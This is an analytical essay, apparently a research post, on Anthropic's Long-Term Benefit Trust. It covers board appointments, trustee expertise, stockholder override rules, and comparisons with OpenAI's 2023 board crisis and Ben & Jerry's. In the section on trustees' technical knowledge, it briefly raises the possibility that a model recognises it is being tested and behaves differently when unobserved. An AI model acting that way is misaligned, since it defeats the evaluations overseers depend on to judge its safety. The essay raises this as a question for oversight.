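The trust was slow to fill the board seats it was entitled to under the phase-in.

| Trust's seat | When the trust could fill it | Director | Date announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023, as planned | Jay Kreps | 29 May 2024 | 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | 28 May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell | 13 February 2026 | 15 months |
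| Fourth | When the board grew to seven seats | Vas Narasimhan | 14 April 2026 | Unknown |

The date for Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, comes from Investing.com's *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic’s board of directors* (2025).

Liddell's place in the table is inferred, because Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined the board without saying who had appointed him. Two months later Anthropic named seven directors and said that the trust's appointees made up a majority, which means at least four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the two Amodeis as the common stockholders' directors and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, an investment firm, as the investors' director. The other four directors, including Liddell, must therefore have been the trust's appointees, and loops counts him among them too.

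The same arithmetic may partly explain the long wait. After Hastings joined, the board had five members, three of whom were the Amodeis and Razavi. The charter as it stood in March 2025 gave only two of five seats to directors the trust did not elect. If the board had stayed at five and the trust had insisted on its third seat, one of the Amodeis would presumably have had to leave, since Razavi represented the investors.

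The board grew instead. By 7 October 2026, as loops describes it, there were seven seats: four for the trust, two for the common stockholders and one for investors with voting preferred stock. The change from three of five seats to four of seven therefore came before the listing, under the old share structure. The larger board allowed both siblings to stay but delayed the trust's majority. Liddell's appointment would have given the trust's appointees a majority on a board of five. On the larger board, it made them three of six, and they did not gain a majority until Narasimhan joined in April.

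The trustees may have been reluctant to push a founder off the board and waited for it to grow. Or they may just have searched slowly. Trustees who hesitate to displace a founder in quiet times might hesitate more in a crisis, whereas a slow search would mean only that three busy people had too much to do.

Either way, the delays reduced the trust's influence on the board. Between May 2024 and May 2025 the board had four members, and the trust had chosen only one of them, Kreps. The trust was entitled to elect a majority from November 2024, so for half a year it had one director on the board when it could have had three.

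### A short-lived majority

The trust's appointees soon lost their majority. In October loops listed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as the trust's directors and described its fourth seat as vacant, so Kreps had left less than six months after Narasimhan arrived. The seat would be listed as vacant whether he resigned or was removed, so the vacancy alone is not evidence that the trustees were dissatisfied with him.

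With that seat empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the other stockholders. The chief executive breaks ties, as loops points out, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines over the release of a model. The trust had this empty seat less than three weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, though an empty seat had seemed a fairly theoretical weakness in the charter.

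The vacancy also complicates the account of how the founders gained control of the general vote. If Kreps had already left when the board approved the founders' new share, the directors elected by the trust could no longer have defeated the proposal outright, but they could have tied the vote. The charter of March 2025 denied the chief executive his tie-breaking vote where he had a conflict of interest, and Dario Amodei stood to gain from the share. If that rule still applied, the proposal needed the support of at least one director elected by the trust.

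### The kind of director the trust chose

Anthropic gave mostly commercial reasons for the trust's first appointment to the board. It praised Kreps for building and scaling technology companies and said his knowledge of data infrastructure would help it serve business customers. In the same announcement, it said Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded research on the risks of AI. Muehlhauser was probably the board member closest to the field of AI safety.

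The later choices fit the public mission better. Hastings had given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. In the statement Anthropic published, Shah cited Hastings's business experience, philanthropy and "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges". Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and then White House deputy chief of staff.

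Narasimhan's background is perhaps the most relevant. According to Anthropic, he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company has to persuade an outside regulator that a drug is safe before selling it, and sometimes spends years on one that fails. A director used to those rules may find it normal to hold back a product while tests continue.

None of the four is a specialist in catastrophic risks from AI. All are experienced executives whom a large company without a public mission might also have wanted. Shah's description of the trust's role in April 2026 partly explains this. He said it was to appoint directors who will make sure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". Someone who has run a listed company is well qualified to look after the commitment to stockholders, and at least Hastings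 and Narasimhan also had some claim to be qualified for the public benefit mission.

Directors elected by the trust have since taken the board posts that usually involve questioning management. Hastings is the lead independent director, as The Standard reported when the prospectus came out, and the trustees elected both members of the safety and risk committee, Liddell and Narasimhan. If safety staff were worried about a model, directors elected by the trust should be among the first to hear of it, provided that staff or management bring their concerns to the committee.

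### Advice given in private

When Anthropic announced Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke, it described the trustees' advice to the board and management in general terms but did not name any decision the trustees had influenced.

The absence of a public dispute proves little about whether the trustees have influenced the company, because quiet influence would leave no public trace. Suppose a trustee tells Dario Amodei that the tests on a new model seem inadequate, and he adds three weeks of testing. Nobody outside the company would know that the release had been delayed.

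A serious defeat might be easier to notice, because a trustee who lost a fight with management over something important could resign and say why. The known departures do not look like that. Bahl said on leaving that she had been "impressed by the seriousness with which Anthropic's leadership approaches questions of safety", and Robinson similarly praised the company's commitment to its mission. Anthropic published both statements, so they are not independent assessments, but a trustee who had left in anger would probably have declined to provide one. The statements make an open break unlikely, though they do not rule out smaller disagreements.

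The trustees could tell the public much more without revealing their advice. In a short annual report, they could state how often they had met, how many times they had asked for information, and whether the company had ever refused. The public could then at least tell whether the trust uses its powers. As loops notes, the trust does not have to file anything about the trust agreement, so it has no obligation to be open about its basic rules either.

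### Do the trustees need to be AI safety experts?

Zvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety, which is hard to dispute as a description of the trustees. None of those who have served since Christiano left in April 2024 has worked mainly as an AI safety researcher. Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields in 2023, but in July 2026 it described their experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics".

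Zvi meant this as a criticism, but there is a reasonable case for Anthropic's trustees. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it argued that AI "will affect more than technology or business" and that the trust's membership should reflect this. When it first explained why it wanted a trust, it cited national security and economic disruption as well as threats to humanity. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on the most advanced AI models. It would be difficult to find people better qualified on national security and economic disruption, two of the three dangers Anthropic listed.

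The trustees' main power, electing and removing directors, also calls for judgment about people. They don't run tests or write safety rules. Someone who has led a central bank knows how an independent institution behaves under pressure from politicians and markets, and that may be more useful in a trustee than the ability to read code.

The new members also answer the older complaint that too many trustees came from effective altruism. By October 2026 only Shah remained from that group, and the newcomers had made their careers in government, law, economics and science. But the trust probably lost some of that movement's concern with catastrophic risks when it broadened its membership.

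Experience in national security policy does not necessarily make a trustee cautious, either, because it can support arguments both for and against slowing down. When Fontaine joined the trust, Dario Amodei said it was essential that democracies "maintain leadership in responsible AI development". A trustee who agreed might think a six-month delay would help China and vote for directors who would avoid one. Another trustee with the same background might worry more about spies stealing a dangerous model and want the company to stop until its security was better.

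The trustees' lack of technical knowledge matters most when they have to decide what to ask. Suppose the company tells them that a model behaved safely in every test run. If the model does something dangerous 1% of the time, there is still about a 37% chance that 100 independent runs would all look safe. A trustee would have to know to ask how many runs there were, and whether the model could tell it was being tested, because it might behave differently when it was not.

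Stubbs is well placed to ask about the number of runs. CNA described him as an experimental physicist who was on the team that helped discover the accelerating expansion of the universe, work that depends on knowing how far to trust a measurement. He has also written about the difficulty of reproducing research that uses AI, since a model may give different answers to the same question. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. His experience measuring supernovae is unlikely to be enough to judge whether a model is hiding something from its testers, which is a more specialized problem.

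The trustees could get help with it. Their agreement with the company lets them ask for resources as well as information, and Anthropic has promised to bring in outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced on its *News* page a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on this work, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If the trustees see the evaluators' findings directly, they will depend less on what management chooses to tell them. They would need to keep in mind that Accenture also does other business with Anthropic.

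Outside evaluators can answer trustees' questions, but they can't take part when the trustees choose directors or decide whether a warning is serious enough to act on. This is the best reason to want at least one AI safety researcher on the trust. Stubbs's appointment left one seat empty, so the trustees could add a safety researcher without losing any policy experience.

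## Does the design bind Anthropic to its mission?

The choice of trustees matters only if the company cannot take away their powers when it dislikes how they use them. On the self-binding reading, Anthropic's founders deliberately made those powers difficult to take away, both for themselves and for investors.

Suppose a woman who keeps spending her savings moves them to an account that requires her sister's signature for every withdrawal. This works if she does it before she is tempted and her sister gains nothing from the withdrawals, but it works less well if her sister depends on her for rent.

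The founders gave up board seats in a similar way. When Anthropic amended its charter in May 2023, investors valued the company at nearly $5 billion. The charter set a schedule with a fixed final date, so the founders did not have to agree to give up the seats again once the company was worth more. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth over $2 trillion, about 400 times as much. Founders first considering a trust at that valuation would have had far more to give up, and their investors would have had far more reason to refuse. The trustees owned no shares, so they did not stand to gain from the rising share price. The stockholder override also became harder to use in November 2025.

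Anthropic's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, described the design in similar terms. They wrote that the company wanted a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility", and that the ways of amending the trust were consistent with "the need for commitment and durability". People bind themselves for occasions when they expect temptation to be greatest, and Anthropic's stated aim concerned such occasions. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's post of September 2023, said it wanted directors to have the right incentives "at key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond Anthropic.

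However, the lawyers mentioned durability in a sentence about flexibility, and they wrote that the company needed to be committed. That is not quite the same as the founders being committed, because people within a company have different interests. The founders could constrain investors without constraining themselves, which would protect the founders' judgment whether or not they stayed loyal to the mission.

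### The argument that the trust might be powerless

The best-known challenge to the self-binding reading is the essay that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch posted on 27 May 2024, before he had seen the charter. His argument had five steps:

1. Stockholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent.
2. Anthropic had not said how large a majority they needed, so outsiders could not judge how hard this was.
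3. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to do it.
4. Trustees who expected to lose their powers if they angered stockholders might avoid angering them. The override could therefore weaken the trust even if nobody ever used it.
5. Publishing strong terms would have cost Anthropic very little, so its silence suggested that the terms were weak.

Stein-Perlman concluded only that the public evidence was consistent with a trust "quite subordinate to stockholders". He objected to Anthropic keeping the trust agreement secret. If the company would not publish it, he thought letting an auditor read it and publish an opinion might be enough. He did not want the trustees to have as much power as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need power over them in case they acted illegitimately, or to satisfy investors.

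The fourth step would explain why a weak trust might never have a public fight with anyone. But a threat to remove someone's powers works only if they value those powers more than what they would have to give up to keep them. A trustee who believed a launch could kill thousands of people would probably try to stop it, even if they lost the position afterwards. Directors elected by the trust could also postpone a launch at a single meeting, while stockholders would need time to organize an override.

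A trustee might decide that a small act of caution, such as another two weeks of testing, was not worth a quarrel with investors, and might decide the same about every new model. So the threat probably does more to discourage routine caution than to prevent action in an emergency. Anthropic said the trust was meant for extreme events, where this part of the argument is weakest. But trustees who have given way to investors for years may find it hard to recognize when they should stop.

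### What readers and Anthropic's staff replied

One reader of the AI Lab Watch essay called the word "powerless" a "huge overstatement". The reader would have used it only if investors could easily stop the trust from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of this below 5%. Another reader thought people should put the chance that the trust was powerless at 10% or more, and offered to bet on it. Much of their disagreement was about what "powerless" means.

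The charter later showed that the first reader was right about investors but a little too confident about simple majorities. Until November 2025, the investors could not have met the stockholder part of the test alone, but the founders and investors together could have met it with simple majorities.

The two readers also disagreed about the OpenAI board that failed to get rid of Sam Altman in 2023. The second reader thought it fair to call that board effectively powerless. The first replied that the board had a real power that failed once. This reader pointed out that prediction markets had often given Altman less than a 50% chance of a quick return, so perhaps the board could have won in slightly different circumstances.

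A third objection in the thread was that market prices reflect only what traders know. If a coin has already landed under a cup, people who cannot see it will bet at even odds. Altman's return may have been almost certain from the start because of facts traders did not know, such as how far Microsoft would go to help him. This is a good objection to using the prices as evidence that the board nearly won, but it does not show that the board was bound to lose.

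In a comment on a copy of the AI Lab Watch essay, Ozzie Gooen took the more general view that few boards are very effective, that outsiders find it hard to tell which ones are, and that people should therefore expect any such structure to be mediocre until they see strong evidence otherwise. When asked whether he meant ineffective by design or in practice, he said in practice. His view is harder for Anthropic to answer than Stein-Perlman's, because publishing an excellent trust agreement would not show that the trustees were willing to use it.

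Anthropic said little. A reader who had often asked its employees to clarify the company's commitments reported that they had all said they couldn't. Stein-Perlman said he had told some of the staff about his concerns before publishing his essay. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied to the essay that he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

One of his requests was that the company say whether the trust had elected any directors, and two days later the company announced the election of Jay Kreps. A search for a director takes much longer than two days, so the essay can at most have affected the timing of the announcement.

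### Does silence mean that the terms were weak?

The last step of Stein-Perlman's argument depends on how often companies with strong terms keep them private. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies with trusts like Anthropic's, 100 have strong terms and 100 have weak ones, and 90 of those with weak terms keep them secret. If only ten of the companies with strong terms do the same, a company that keeps its terms secret has a 90% chance of having weak ones. But if 70 of them do, perhaps because their lawyers advise it, the chance falls to 56%, only slightly above the 50% chance for any company in the group.

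Anthropic might have kept quiet about the trust's terms even if they were strong. If its employees would not clarify any of the company's commitments, their silence about the trust was weak evidence about the trust in particular. A reader of the AI Lab Watch essay also suggested that the terms might be embarrassingly strong. Six months after the chaos at OpenAI, Anthropic might not have wanted investors, staff or business partners to dwell on the possibility that outsiders could overturn its decisions.

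Another reader answered that the major investors presumably knew the terms already. The explanation could still hold for customers, recruits and smaller investors. Stein-Perlman said he had never heard anyone from Anthropic give this reason, and that the company sometimes boasted about the trust's independence and about some investors' dislike of it. If so, Anthropic is probably not keeping the terms secret to hide the trust's independence.

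Stein-Perlman had said that Anthropic could easily publish the voting thresholds, and that he could hardly imagine why it would not unless they were weak. When he obtained the charter later in 2024, he tentatively judged most of the thresholds reasonable. Amazon and Google, the investors he had worried about, turned out to hold no voting shares.

On the one point he could check, the terms Anthropic had kept quiet about were mostly better than he had feared. That should reduce confidence in inferring bad terms from the company's silence, but less so for the trust agreement, which he could not read. Anyone can order a Delaware company's charter, so its drafters knew that critics might one day examine it. They had no such reason to be careful with a private agreement.

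A commitment can bind people without being public. But secrecy removes one kind of protection, because journalists, former employees and stockholders cannot complain that a promise was broken if they have never read it.

### Pressure from employees and suppliers

Stein-Perlman worried about investors' votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI may have protected themselves against the wrong people.

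The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments under pressure from the market. In their explanation, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by doing something harmful. Suppose a stockholder would gain $10,000 by selling to the bidder but would happily give up $50,000 to prevent the harm. If her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth $5 to her, so she sells. When thousands of stockholders reason this way, the bidder wins even if most of them would have preferred to prevent the harm. Directors who expect this may do the harmful thing first, to keep the share price high and deter the bidder.

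Hart and Zingales suggested several defenses, including charter clauses, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic has had something like all of them since its listing. As long as the founders' company holds the Class F share, a bidder cannot buy a majority of the general vote at any price.

The chapter's own argument is about "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also own a large stake in the company's future profits. Ordinary employees often prefer a cautious company, since they may lose their jobs if a reckless one goes bankrupt. But employees with valuable stock share in the gains from taking risks. They also have more influence than ordinary stockholders, because the company cannot operate without them.

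OpenAI is the main example. Its nonprofit board had no stockholders and no duty to make a profit, so on paper it was better protected from investors than Anthropic's trust has ever been. When employees threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal, Microsoft assured them of jobs. The employees also had a great deal of money at stake. After the dismissal, some outside investors considered valuing the stock at zero, but a share sale that closed a few months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. This account of the board's defeat is presented in the chapter as partly speculative, and employees may have been defending a leader they admired as well as their money.

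Much of the argument applies to Anthropic. Zvi quoted the company's prospectus, which reported revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, with a staff of about 5,300. Losing even a few hundred employees could do serious damage. He also cited a report that Anthropic had agreed to spend $111 billion on cloud computing from Google and $110 billion with Amazon. Both companies hold stock that normally carries no vote, but they can still influence Anthropic as important suppliers.

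Anthropic depends less on one supplier than OpenAI did in 2023, and it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Zvi put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If these fell due evenly over ten years, the company could cover them for about 20 months without any revenue, so delaying one model by a few months would not threaten its survival. This weakens the older worry that a board short of cash would have to accept whatever a large technology company demanded.

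Employees could use their influence to support the trustees as well as oppose them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and The Straits Times reported that they have since diverged from other companies at times to pursue their own vision of AI safety. Anthropic's staff could similarly threaten to leave if the company ignored a serious warning from the trustees. But the trustees give their advice in private, so staff might not know about the warning. Staff would also hear from the chief executive every week during a dispute, and might never have met a trustee.

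*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also suggests some possible remedies. A company could give employees more stock if it met safety targets and less if it did not. *Amoral Drift* considers an outside body like Anthropic's trust the most trustworthy judge of whether the targets were met. But such awards usually depend on about three years of performance, while a researcher's mistake might cause harm only after ten. Companies could also borrow from lenders who agree to forgo repayment if the company keeps to its mission, and use the cash to pay employees who would otherwise receive stock. Few lenders would accept such terms, and certainly not enough to fund frontier models.

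The chapter is also skeptical about the trustees. Research suggests that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and two had already left, so they may never come to feel that way. But short terms matter less if the trustees keep renewing them. Neil Buddy Shah had served for three years by October 2026, which is long enough to become attached to an institution.

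Competitive pressure is harder to defend against than pressure from stockholders or staff, because trustees can remove a director who is too eager to please investors but cannot stop a rival from releasing a better model. According to Zvi, Anthropic's prospectus presents using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also read it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and thought it played down the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety".

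### Who must consent to undo it?

A commitment binds someone only if they need another person's consent to escape it. That person should also have different aims and be hard to replace or pressure. The answer to whether the design binds people differs for investors, managers and founders, and the listing changed the answers. The table leaves out changes that the trustees support.

| Who wants to undo the trust | Consent needed under the old charter, from November 2025 | Consent needed under the new charter |
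|---|---|---|
| Investors | The founders or nearly all other voting stockholders, and at least 75% of the board | The founders and employees, on Zvi's reading |
| Managers who are not founders | The same stockholders and directors | The founders and other employees, on Zvi's reading |
| Founders | Most of the investors, and at least 75% of the board | Employees, on Zvi's reading, and possibly the trust's directors or trustees |

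The design clearly binds investors. They could not easily end the trust under the old charter, and under the new one they cannot do so without people whose interests differ from theirs in important ways. But the law is still more useful to investors who want profit than to those who want caution. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but presumably would not sue those who allowed a dangerous and profitable strategy. The investors' right to enforce the trust's purpose is therefore unlikely to help much when the trustees are too lenient.

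Executives who are not founders have never been able to undo the trust by themselves. After the listing, even a hired chief executive would have no more say in an override than any other employee. But managers do not need to end the trust if it fails to use its powers. By October 2026 the trust had lost its board majority because a seat was empty, though nobody had voted to change the charter. The design binds managers only as far as the trustees fill the board seats they control and choose directors who will stand up to management.

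The founders under the old charter are the most important case for the self-binding reading. Their own route to overriding the trust required investors' agreement. Investors might well have agreed to the release of a dangerous model for profit, since they stood to profit too, but they would have refused to let the founders give the technology away. The requirement therefore protected investors' money better than it protected the mission.

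The board provided better protection once the trust had filled enough seats, but it may have provided very little before then. For a year, Kreps was the only director chosen by the trustees on a board of four, and the other three made up exactly 75% of it. If the charter counted only sitting directors, and no other clause required the trust's own consent, the founders and investors could have ended the trust during that year without Kreps's agreement.

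They did not do so, which is to their credit, but the credit is due to their restraint and not to the design. The trust's directors could not block a change to the charter until Reed Hastings joined the board in May 2025. If the same 75% rule still applied once the board had seven members, at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to support any change. By then the design bound the founders fairly tightly.

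Zvi reads the new charter as meaning that the founders now need the employees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' Class E stock as carrying votes on "specified protections", which fits his reading. In 2024, a reader of the AI Lab Watch essay made a proposal with a similar purpose. The reader wanted an override to require agreement among many independent people, and suggested basing each stockholder's votes on the square root of their shares. An investor with a million shares would then have 1,000 votes and an employee with 10,000 shares would have 100, a ratio of ten to one instead of 100 to one.

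A large investor could get around this by dividing its shares among many small companies. A hundred companies with 10,000 shares each would have 10,000 votes between them. Anthropic avoided this problem by tying employees' votes almost entirely to the stock they had pledged to charity. But the employees work for the founders and depend on them for their income.

Libnanews reported separate amendment conditions for the Class T stock. If those conditions give the trustees or their directors a veto, the founders are still bound by people they do not employ. If not, the new charter relies heavily on the conscience and courage of Anthropic's staff.

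The founders' control of the general vote is a separate problem for the view that Anthropic has bound itself to its mission. Before the listing, a business ethics professor argued in *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the trust was the best remaining way to hold a leading AI company's founders to their mission. The professor called this "faint praise" and feared that founder control might "effectively" surpass the trust's power. That fear is overstated where the board is concerned. The trust elects most of the directors and the founders elect only the others, so Popular AI was right to warn against comparing the two powers as though they were shares of the same vote.

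The criticism is stronger when applied to the founders' willingness to bind themselves. Anthropic needed some way to stop outside investors from controlling the general vote after the listing, but it could have given the 50.1% share to the trust instead of the founders. People who feared their own future judgment would have had good reason to prefer that. The best argument against giving the trust the share is that five trustees who choose their own successors would then have controlled both the general vote and the entire board, and nobody could have corrected them. Dividing power between the trust and the founders was a sensible answer to that danger, but it also gave the founders more power over the general vote than they had before.

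The design may bind the founders' successors most tightly, since an override may become impossible once the founders' and employees' special shares expire. The Standard reported that Anthropic expects to outlive its founding group. But if Zvi is right that the founders will stay in control until after AI begins to advance too fast for anyone to predict, the commitment will become most binding only after the decisions it was meant to govern have been made.

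## Does the design serve to reassure investors?

Two months after Anthropic published its case for the trust, a crisis at OpenAI gave investors reason to worry about any AI company whose directors did not answer to them. The Anthropic executives' response is the most direct evidence that the trust's limits helped reassure the company's investors.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes what happened when the directors used their control.

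On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Concern that he was rushing products to market was apparently one reason, though Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may simply have disliked him. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary but learned of the decision only moments beforehand. When an executive objected that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, a director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. On 22 November the board reinstated Altman as chief executive, and every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to step down.

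### Could the same thing happen at Anthropic?

TIME reported that Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told all of them that it could not. Dario Amodei was more careful, telling the magazine that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen". Kantrowitz (2023), in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, thought OpenAI's troubles gave Anthropic an opportunity but also asked, "Can we trust the structure?"

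Israel's best argument rests on the seats that stockholders elected. OpenAI's directors had chosen one another, whereas the trust was entitled to only one of Anthropic's five seats in November 2023 and had not yet filled it, so the trustees had no director who could vote to dismiss anyone. The phase-in also gave investors time to see what kind of director the trust chose before it could choose a majority. But this protection ended in November 2024, when the trust became entitled to choose a majority of the board, which could ordinarily dismiss the chief executive.

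The trust's purpose was also reassuring to investors, because Anthropic's trustees had to weigh the stockholders' financial interests along with the mission, while OpenAI's directors had no obligation to consider profit. Fried and Reiter point out that nothing stopped the trustees from always putting investors first.

The stockholder override is harder to fit into Israel's answer. Stockholders could hardly have used it to reinstate a dismissed chief executive within five days, so it could only deter directors from dismissing one. The old charter also required a 75% board vote for an amendment, and once the trust had elected enough directors to dismiss a chief executive, it had elected enough to block an amendment. Investors could therefore have used the override most easily when the trust had elected too few directors to harm them, unless the unpublished trust agreement gave them a quicker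 route.

The old charter's 61% rule may have protected investors better. Under it, some board decisions could require a larger majority or the approval of the investors' director. Fried and Reiter note that the trust's four directors made up less than 60% of the enlarged board of seven. If the private list of decisions covered by the rule was long enough, the trust's majority might have had "mere blocking rights". Its directors could then have refused to approve a merger but could not have dismissed the chief executive on their own. An investor worried about another OpenAI would want roughly that arrangement.

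Fried and Reiter also disagree with other accounts about who the trust's directors were. They count Daniela Amodei among the four and list Chris Liddell as a director elected by the common stockholders, while loops, whose list fits Anthropic's announcements, counts Liddell among the four and lists Amodei as elected by the stockholders. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust's majority in April 2026 included Amodei, the company's president, and a revolt against management was even less likely.

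Israel's answer was correct when he gave it but too strong for the years that followed. Amodei's "much harder" has proved more accurate. The episode is also better evidence of how Anthropic used the design than of why the design existed. The company had adopted the trust and the override before OpenAI's crisis, so fear of a repeat cannot have been the original reason for either.

### Why investors might prefer an ambiguous promise

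Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), published in the Harvard Business Review, drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from OpenAI's crisis. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Tallarita argues that the profit motive persists even in a company designed to resist it. Microsoft had no formal say at OpenAI, but by offering to hire Altman and his colleagues, it could in effect "buy" the company without paying its stockholders.

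Tallarita also doubts that a perfect restriction on profit could last. If one AI company signed a contract that completely ruled out pursuing profit, while another left some doubt about how much profit it would give up, the second would find it much easier to raise money because investors want profits. It could then buy more computing power and overtake the first.

Anthropic's design fits this argument well. Neither the public benefit form nor the trust's purpose specifies how much weight profit should get against the mission. An investor can read this as a promise that profit still matters, while a safety researcher can read it as a promise that profit will not always come first. This ambiguity helps a company raise money whether or not its founders intended it to, so it is only weak evidence that they did.

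Tallarita recommends that AI companies appoint boards with more varied viewpoints and ways of thinking than an ordinary company's board. He would rather combine profit with safety than try to suppress greed, which would seem to favor Anthropic's structure over the one OpenAI had in 2023. But he warns that good governance at either company can help only for a while, and he thinks governments will eventually need legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation or biohazards.

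### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter worry that people appointed to guard a company's mission may do too much, as well as too little. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians", and their main example comes from an ice cream company. Most critics of the trust ignore this danger and usually complain that the guardians will do too little, because the company needs money and its staff own stock.

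When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the subsidiary a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine went to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the independent directors looked after Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The two sides kept their disputes private for about two decades.

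In July 2021 the independent directors, who opposed sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, overrode Unilever's objections and had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked, so the directors had helped bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream business in December 2025.

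Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period around the announcement. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The larger figure covers a longer period, so more events unrelated to ice cream could have affected the price.

Even the smaller figure probably overstates the directors' responsibility. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and a news story that Fried and Reiter cite attributes a 6% fall in the shares to rising commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% fall is about $9 billion, nearly the whole loss. The pension funds' sales came to almost $1 billion by Gioino's account, less than 1% of the company. The dispute clearly harmed Unilever through lawsuits, boycotts and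 bad publicity, but nobody can work out the cost from the share price.

Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. That doesn't discredit his account, but other scholars read the case differently. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) treats Ben & Jerry's as a company with a social purpose and no protection from an "unchecked parent corporation". On that reading, the mission suffered because its guardians had too little power, and giving the owner a way to remove them would have made things worse.

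### How a kill switch is supposed to help

Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's stockholder override a "kill switch", the phrase that Vox had used for the trust itself. For Vox the trustees held the switch and could turn off a dangerous AI. For Fried and Reiter the investors held it and could turn off the trustees. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A goal such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company cannot design pay or targets that reward guardians for achieving it.
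2. Guardians who choose their own successors do not answer to investors either.
3. They may therefore harm investors and damage their own mission at the same time, as happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.
4. Guardians whom investors can remove will avoid actions that most investors would find unreasonable.
5. Investors are unlikely to remove them when humanity is really in danger. Most would agree with the guardians, and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention.

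They claim only that an override can protect the mission from the guardians' own blunders, and they concede that it also makes the guardians less able to achieve that mission. They warn regulators that an override would "substantially degrade" guardians' ability to protect society. Fried described the same trade-off to Gioino, saying that if investors strongly dislike a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off".

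Whether that is good depends on the plan. Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to stop selling Claude to every company that flies its executives on private jets. The policy would cost a lot and do little for AI safety, so investors would be right to object. Now suppose they want to delay a model because it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that harms people who have never used it. The stockholders would lose money in both cases, and trustees who only wanted to avoid removal would drop both plans.

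The fifth step is supposed to separate these cases, but it works best when the danger is obvious and threatens the investors too. Anthropic created the trust because stockholders can gain from risks that fall mostly on other people. If investors reliably supported caution whenever the public was in danger, Anthropic would have much less need for trustees.

The two failures are also mixed evidence that an override protects the mission. OpenAI's directors lost because employees and Microsoft had the power to defeat them, and an override would not have changed that. It might have stopped the directors from trying to remove Altman, but that would have been better for their mission only if they were bound to lose. If they were right about Altman and could have won with better preparation, backing off would have been a mistake.

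### Can three companies prove the point?

Fried and Reiter found only three companies in which guardians could override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit. They excluded companies such as Hershey, whose controlling trust supports a school and needs Hershey to make money. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves very little evidence. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, so it did not choose its arrangement freely, and Ben & Jerry's had a single owner rather than many investors.

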